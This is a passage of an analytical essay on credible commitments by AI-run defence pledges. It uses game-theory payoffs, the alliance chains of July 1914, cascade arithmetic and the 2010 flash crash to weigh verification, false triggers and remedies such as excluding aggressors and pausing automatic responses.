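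Leskelä concludes that AI systems will probably find it easier to commit to cooperation than to threats, because verification takes effort from both sides and the target of a threat has little reason to help. A kidnapper can't hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. Leskelä makes an exception for "dumber mechanisms", simple automatic devices that suit destructive threats because anyone can see how they work.

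A defence pledge is both a promise to V and a threat to A, so V would gladly help to check it, but A is the one that has to be convinced. Whether A would cooperate depends on when D asks. Suppose D has already decided and A thinks there is an even chance that the pledge is real. If A doesn't check, it attacks and expects a payoff of 40. If it can check first without giving anything up, it keeps the peace when the pledge is real and attacks when it isn't, for an average payoff of 45, a gain of 5.

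Before D decides, A would prefer to make inspection impossible. If D knew that A would never look, D would have no reason to bind itself, and A could attack unopposed and get 60. D can avoid this by publishing evidence that A's own generals and allies will see even if A's government doesn't ask for it. This makes a defence pledge easier to verify than a kidnapper's threat, though harder than a trade agreement that both sides want.

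The exception for simple devices helps D only partly. A mechanism that responds to any large force crossing V's border could be simple enough for A to understand, but not if it also has to determine whether V provoked the attack.

### Checking a neural network by running copies

Leskelä doubts that even a much more capable system could read another's intentions from its neural connections. Biologists can't fully explain the behaviour of a worm with only 302 neurons, despite years of work. Two commenters on *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, another version of the survey, are more optimistic.

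One commenter suggests that two neural networks could exchange their code and run copies of each other in invented situations, such as one that offers a chance to betray the other. Neither would need to understand how the other works. The other commenter argues that the worm is a poor comparison, because biologists seem to know how its neurons are connected but not how strong the connections are, so they can't run a copy. A neural network's owner has all this information. This commenter also thinks that examining a network may be easier than disguising its intentions, and that an agent could address the risk of later changes by committing to use one particular network, for example through a blockchain.

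The proposal has become more practical since Leskelä wrote. A has to know that it has received the true model, and cryptographic proofs can now show that a model's answers match a published commitment. Copies would also give A more relevant evidence than general tests do, because A could run D's model against A's actual war plan instead of attacks that an examiner has made up.

### Why a defender may refuse inspection

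If the copy defended V, A could change its plan and try again. With enough attempts, A might find an attack that the model misses, or learn how much territory it could take without triggering a response. D would then have convinced A that the system was real, but also shown A how to get past it.

Arms control has the same difficulty. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) reports that in the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections could help distinguish underground tests from earthquakes, but they also created opportunities for spying. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests. Daley draws on Coe and Vaynman, who explain that arms control is rare because access that reassures a rival can also reveal weaknesses the rival could exploit in a war. AI may make this worse,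 because better tools for detecting violations are also better at extracting secrets from the same data.

Whether D should accept inspection depends on what A already believes. Suppose D has installed a real system, and inspection would convince A of this but give it a 20% chance of finding a blind spot. If A's belief is 0.6 without inspection, A attacks and D ends up fighting, for a payoff of −10. With inspection, D gets 5 if A finds nothing and 0 if A attacks through the blind spot, for an average of 4, so D should accept. But if A's belief is already 0.8, D gets 5 without inspection and should refuse. A may not be able to tell this refusal from that of a defender with no system, in which case refusing could push A's belief below 0.75.

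D could publish its rule without giving A a safe limit to exploit. Suppose a small grab would raise A's payoff from 30 to 35 if D did nothing, but lower it to 20 if D responded. D's program could respond to grabs of this size with probability ⅓. A's expected payoff would then be 35 × ⅔ + 20 × ⅓ = 30, the same as if it didn't try. A larger grab would need a higher probability. The random choice would have to happen after the grab, so that A couldn't predict it by running a copy of the program. D would also have to accept some risk of war over a small piece of V's territory.

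D could also limit what the tests reveal. Daley imagines a jointly run secretariat that receives narrowly defined records of how countries use their AI chips. A similar body could choose the simulated attacks in secret, run them on D's model and tell A only how many the model answered. If A trusted the body to choose difficult attacks, A would learn how reliable the model was without learning which attacks it had missed.

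## Chains of pledges: July 1914 and automatic systems

Even if D convinces A that its pledge is real, A may have its own defender, which D's intervention could bring into the war. Many people have explained the First World War this way. In 1914, an assassination in the Balkans led within six weeks to a war among five of Europe's six great powers, most of which had promised to defend one of the others.

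### How each country entered the war

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb nationalist shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia, and on 5 July the German emperor promised to support it even if war with Russia followed, a promise historians call the "blank cheque". *July Crisis 1914* (Mombauer 2018, 1914-1918-Online) explains that Austro-Hungarian ministers then wrote an ultimatum that they meant Serbia to reject. Serbia accepted almost all of it. Austria-Hungary still declared war on 28 July, though no treaty required it to.

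Russia had no treaty duty to defend Serbia either, but it saw itself as the protector of the Slavic peoples. It began preparing for war on 26 July and was mobilising its army by the end of the month. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August. The *Dual Alliance with Austria (October 7, 1879)* (German History in Documents and Images) obliged Germany to help Austria-Hungary with its whole strength if Russia attacked. Russia had mobilised but hadn't attacked, so the treaty didn't yet require Germany to fight.

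Germany planned to defeat France quickly before turning on Russia, so it declared war on France on 3 August and invaded Belgium the next day to reach French territory. France had promised to fight Germany if Germany attacked Russia. That promise is the clearest case of an alliance that required a state to go to war, but Germany attacked France before anyone could see whether France would keep it.

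Britain declared war on Germany on 4 August. It had an understanding with France and Russia but, as The Open University points out, no binding alliance with them. Its cabinet remained divided until Germany threatened Belgium, whose neutrality Britain had guaranteed in 1839. Austria-Hungary, whose quarrel with Serbia had started the crisis, declared war on Russia only after Britain had entered the war.

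| Date | Entry | Obligation behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary against Serbia | None |
| 1 August | Germany against Russia | The blank cheque; the treaty covered only a Russian attack |
| 3 August | Germany against France | None, though France had a duty to help Russia |
| 4 August | Britain against Germany | The guarantee of Belgian neutrality; no alliance with France or Russia |
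| 6 August | Austria-Hungary against Russia | The treaty with Germany, which covered only a Russian attack |

One clause did resemble an automatic trigger. The Franco-Russian convention (reproduced by W. W. Norton, 1997) committed both countries to mobilise all their forces at once, "without need of a previous agreement", if any member of the opposing alliance mobilised. Austria-Hungary mobilised part of its army in November 1912, during a war in the Balkans, and the clause, read literally, required France and Russia to mobilise completely. According to *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder, 1990), Russia only delayed the discharge of a year's draftees and sent a light security force to the border, and the crisis passed. A program that applied the clause as written might have started the First World War in 1912.

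### Whether the alliances pulled states in

Christensen and Snyder studied "chain-ganging", in which a state that goes to war drags in its allies. They took the idea from the political scientist Kenneth Waltz. When several powers are about equally strong, each depends on its allies for security, so it can't restrain a reckless ally by threatening to stay out. Waltz's example is Germany, which would have stood alone in the middle of Europe if Austria-Hungary had collapsed.

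But dependence on allies doesn't always have this effect. Before the Second World War, the European powers were in much the same position, and each tried to leave the fighting to the others. Christensen and Snyder attribute the difference to what governments believed about attack and defence. In 1914 most of them wrongly expected a quick attack to succeed, so they feared an ally might be beaten if they delayed. By the late 1930s they remembered the trenches, wrongly expected defenders to hold out, and thought it was safe to wait.

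These beliefs also shaped the war plans. Germany had earlier planned a limited attack on Russia while defending against France, which might have kept a war in Eastern Europe. The Schlieffen Plan replaced that plan and sent most of the army against France first, so any war with Russia would immediately spread to the west. After Russia gave France only weak support in a crisis over Morocco in 1911, France came to fear abandonment more than entrapment. Some French officials thought it would be best if a war began in the Balkans, because Russia would then be sure to take part.

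*Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?* (Tierney 2011) argues that the logic of chain-ganging theory is flawed and that chain-ganging did not cause the outbreak of war in 1914. Christensen and Snyder replied in *Multipolarity, Perceptions, and the Tragedy of 1914* that they had tried to explain only why the war spread across the continent, not why it began.

The table supports both sides. Austria-Hungary chose to attack Serbia, and Mombauer concludes that leaders in Vienna and Berlin deliberately used the assassination to start a war they had long wanted. Several later entries were also choices that no treaty compelled. But it is hard to see why a war over Serbia would have reached Belgium within a week without the alliances and the plans built around them.

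Gartzke and Lupu (2012) argue in *Trading on Preconceptions* that when the Western powers tried to make their alliances more credible, they handed control of their foreign policy to partners with weaker economic reasons to avoid war. With a binding program, D would give up even more control, because whether it went to war would depend on what A and V did.

### Italy's way out

Italy belonged to the Triple Alliance with Germany and Austria-Hungary but stayed neutral in August 1914. The treaty required members to help a partner at war with two or more great powers only if the partner had been attacked "without direct provocation" (German History in Documents and Images, *Triple Alliance with Austria and Italy (May 20, 1882)*). According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online, Prime Minister Salandra argued that Italy had no such duty because Austria-Hungary had declared war. The German ambassador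 objected that Russia was the attacker but did not persuade the Italian foreign minister, San Giuliano.

Italy and Austria-Hungary had disagreed about the clause before. In August 1913 Austria-Hungary told its allies that it intended to act against Serbia and called the action "defensive", hoping to invoke the alliance. San Giuliano, Italy's foreign minister, wrote in a telegram quoted in the World War I Document Archive that he thought the treaty didn't apply.

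The condition let Italy stay out of the war without openly breaking its pledge, but Italy also had other reasons to do so. Most of its parliament opposed the war, and Italy wanted territory that Austria-Hungary held. In 1915 it joined the other side.

Germany could have used a similar condition. *Alliance System 1914* (Kronenbitter 2019) explains that Bismarck, the chancellor who negotiated the treaty of 1879, would help Austria-Hungary only if it had cleared its actions with Berlin and the Russian attack was unprovoked. Emperor Wilhelm II later on several occasions gave up the right to judge whether these conditions were met. A treaty condition therefore lets a government stay out of a war if it wants to, but doesn't stop it from fighting. A program would apply the condition whatever the government wanted, although the government could still send the army itself.

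### A graph of pledges

A network of pledges forms a graph, with a point for each state and an arrow from each defender to the state it protects. This section adds two states to the running example: G, which has promised to defend A, and F, which has promised to defend D. The five states correspond roughly to Austria-Hungary (A), Serbia (V), Russia (D), Germany (G) and France (F) in 1914.

Suppose A attacks V, and D responds by striking A. If G's program responds to any strike on A, G attacks D, F's program responds to the attack on D, and five states are at war. If G's program excludes allies that started the war, G stays out and only A, V and D fight. Putting the same exclusion only in F's program wouldn't stop the war from spreading, because D was defending V and so would still qualify for F's protection.

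G's promise also affects whether A attacks. Suppose G's help would restore A's chance of winning to 0.7, and F's entry would lower it back to 0.4 and raise A's losses to 30.

| Who A expects to enter | A's chance of winning | A's losses | Value of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.7 | 10 | 60 |
| D | 0.4 | 20 | 20 |
| D and G | 0.7 | 20 | 50 |
| D, G and F | 0.4 | 30 | 10 |

Peace is worth 30 to A, so D's pledge deters A if G stays out. With G's blank cheque, A attacks even if D is certain to fight. F's pledge can restore deterrence, but only if A knows about it.

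### How far a chain spreads

Let *r* be the average number of further entries that each entry triggers. The first entry triggers *r* more on average, those trigger *r*² more, and so on. If *r* is below 1, the expected total number of entries, including the first, is 1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*). This is 2 when *r* is 0.5 and 10 when *r* is 0.9.

For example, if each entrant strikes a state with three defenders, and each defender has a 30% chance of responding, *r* is 0.9. About a third of these chains stop after the first entry because nobody responds, and a smaller number of very long chains raise the average to ten. If each defender's chance of responding rises to 50%, *r* is 1.5 and the average total is no longer finite. Such a chain has about a 24% chance of dying out, and otherwise spreads until it runs out of new states to draw in.

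This calculation assumes that every entrant strikes a new state with its own defenders. Real alliances overlap, and Europe in 1914 had only six great powers, so the formula would overstate the number of entries there. The formula is more useful for showing how quickly the danger grows as *r* approaches 1.

It also shows that deterrence conflicts with containment. D's pledge deters A only if A thinks D is at least 75% likely to respond. If every pledge were that reliable and every state had two defenders, *r* would be 1.5. Excluding aggressors from protection could resolve much of this conflict. If defenders still answered at least 75% of unprovoked attacks but wrongly answered only 10% of interventions like D's, *r* would fall to 0.2 after D's entry, and the expected total would be 1.25.

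Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warn that commitments triggered by a few AI agents could cascade through a complex network and do far more damage than the original event. They say this possibility needs careful planning but don't estimate its likelihood. Nobody has measured *r* for real AI systems, and its value would depend more on the rules the systems' owners chose than on the technology.

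### When a visible chain prevents the first attack

If A can see the whole graph, it may decide not to start the chain. In the example, A knows that D and G will enter but may be unsure about F. Attacking is worth 50 to A if F stays out and 10 if F enters, so A keeps the peace if it thinks F is at least 50% likely to enter.

Britain was in a similar position in 1914, because German leaders thought it might stay neutral. Kronenbitter argues that uncertainty about whether alliances would hold encouraged risky decisions more than their rigidity did. The treaties were also partly secret. A public network of verified pledges would have removed some of this uncertainty, and Germany might then have pressed Austria-Hungary to accept mediation. Mombauer thinks we can only speculate about this, although Germany tried to change its war plan at the last minute when British neutrality seemed possible,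 which suggests that it cared whether Britain would fight.

The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, stayed vague both because his cabinet was divided and because he feared that a firm promise would make France or Russia more willing to risk war. *The Deterrence-Versus-Restraint Dilemma in Extended Deterrence* contrasts Britain's failure to deter Germany and restrain its partners with Germany's success after 1879. Germany's alliance with Austria-Hungary that year was meant to deter Russia from challenging Austria-Hungary and to encourage Austria-Hungary to settle its dispute with Russia. By 1881 all three had joined a league. A program could combine deterrence and restraint by promising F's help only if D hadn't provoked the war.

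The longer record of alliances is mixed. Before 1914 they sometimes helped to calm a crisis. Russia backed down over Bosnia in 1909 after Britain and France signalled that they wouldn't support it, and Germany restrained Austria-Hungary in the winter of 1912–13. In both cases the allies prevented a war by withholding help, which a binding program might not let them do. Research suggests that more reliable alliances deter more disputes. But Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* reports that between 1816 and 1965 wars involving major powers were more likely when those powers were split into two alliance blocs. This is a correlation, and states may form blocs because they already expect a war.

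### False triggers across many pledges

A visible network of pledges can deter deliberate attacks, but that doesn't prevent false triggers from faulty sensors. If 100 independent pledges each have a 1% chance per year of being triggered by mistake, the chance of at least one false trigger in a given year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To bring this below 10%, each pledge would need an annual error rate of about 1 in 1,000.

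Each defender might still consider its own pledge worthwhile. With the earlier figures, D would accept a 1% annual risk of entering by mistake if the chance of an attack without the pledge was above 3%. But D's calculation leaves out the other states that its mistake would draw in. One hundred such pledges would produce an average of one false entry a year, and with an *r* of 0.9, the expected total, including the states drawn in, would be ten entries a year.

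Excluding aggressors works differently after a false alarm. If D's program attacks A by mistake, D really is the aggressor, and G should defend A. The exclusion in F's program keeps F from defending D. The war would then involve A, D and G, and perhaps V.

Errors may not be independent. Hammond and colleagues note that many seemingly different agents might rely on the same few AI models, so they could all react to a signal in the same way. If all 100 defenders used the same model and made the same mistakes, the yearly chance of at least one false alarm would fall from 63% to 1%, but a false alarm would trigger all 100 pledges at once. Using different models would avoid this but make isolated errors more frequent.

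### What machine speed adds

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes. A mutual fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, which are bets on the future level of a share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then began selling them. Their trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

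Hammond and colleagues report that the market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and that, according to later research, high-frequency trading programs contributed to the crash but didn't cause it. The official investigation, quoted by the SEC Historical Society, found that automated selling was especially dangerous when the program didn't take prices into account.

A defence program could have a similar flaw if it responded to the size of an opposing force regardless of why the force was there. Suppose D's and G's programs each deploy 10% more troops than the other has just deployed. After eight responses, the latest deployment is more than twice the size of the first. Governments might take weeks to go through these steps. Programs could issue the orders within seconds, although the troops would take longer to move.

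Leaders in 1914 had some time to reconsider, and automatic pledges would have left them even less. After reading Serbia's reply to the ultimatum, Wilhelm II thought there was no longer any reason for war. His chancellor tried to restrain Austria-Hungary a few days later, once it was clear that Britain would fight, but he acted too late and too weakly.

The crash ended after the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause brought buyers back by letting traders enter, change or cancel orders. The pause didn't correct the faulty rule, however. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the original program kept selling for several more minutes, even as prices rose.

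### Remedies and their effect on credibility

Excluding aggressors from protection is the most promising way to contain a deliberate war. It needn't weaken D's promise to V, which should cover only unprovoked attacks. But it puts innocent states at risk, because a program might wrongly blame them, and an attacker that expects this mistake often enough is no longer deterred. States would often try to deceive the program, just as every government in 1914 tried to look like the victim. Adding many conditions could also weaken deterrence. Huang, in a thesis on alliances and deterrence, argues that shallow or conditional pledges before the Second World War encouraged Germany by showing that no ally was both willing and able to intervene.

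D could also cap its response, for example by fighting only inside V's territory. There might then be no strike on A's own territory to trigger G's program. But a weaker response deters A less. If it left A with 25 instead of 20, A would keep the peace only if it were about 86% sure that D would intervene. If it left A with more than 30, A would attack even if it were certain that D would intervene. A cap may also make D's promise easier to believe. If the cap reduced D's loss from 15 to less than 5, D would gain by intervening and wouldn't need a binding commitment.

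A graduated response starts small and increases if the attack continues. This gives A a chance to stop and others time to see what D is doing. An attacker that expects to win within days will care little about what D would do in the third week, so even the first steps have to do enough harm to matter to it.

Delays help catch false alarms but give the attacker time. Suppose A's payoff from a defended attack starts at 20 and rises by 4 for each day that D waits. After two and a half days it reaches 30, and any longer delay makes the attack worthwhile even if D is certain to come. D could wait longer if V had strong defences, as governments in the 1930s thought their allies did. Alternatively, the delay could apply only to pledges triggered by someone else's intervention, so that D would respond to A's attack immediately while G and F had to wait.

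Giving people more time to override an automatic system doesn't guarantee that they will use it well. Hammond and colleagues describe an American missile defence system that shot down a British plane during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it. A human veto can therefore make a pledge less believable without preventing mistakes.

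Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require pauses like the one in 2010 when automated systems behave abnormally. A network of pledges might, for example, freeze all new entries for a day after three states had entered within an hour. A could exploit this by arranging three token entries elsewhere and attacking V during the freeze. If A thought this had more than a one-in-four chance of keeping D out, it would attack. Exempting the first response to any attack would prevent this, but would also exempt a first response to a false alarm.

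A halt is also much harder to arrange between armies than on an exchange, because the exchange could stop trading in its own contracts but no one has that authority over rival states. Nor can anyone undo a missile strike the way exchanges can cancel clearly mistaken trades. Even for traders, a five-second pause may be too short after major news, according to an advisory committee cited in FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, though the committee thought the pause had worked well.

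Hammond and colleagues also recommend research on AI systems that can renegotiate their commitments fairly when circumstances change. If D could cancel its pledge alone, it would do so as soon as A attacked. Requiring V's consent would prevent this but could still reward the attack. Suppose A has attacked, D is about to intervene, and the three can call off the war before anyone suffers losses. Fighting would give A 20 and V 50, so both would prefer a settlement that gave A 35 and V 65. D would also agree, to avoid the losses of a war. But A had only 30 before the attack, so attacking and then negotiating would gain it 5. The pledge could prevent this by allowing only a settlement that restores the original division, which would still let the parties call off a war that began with a false alarm.
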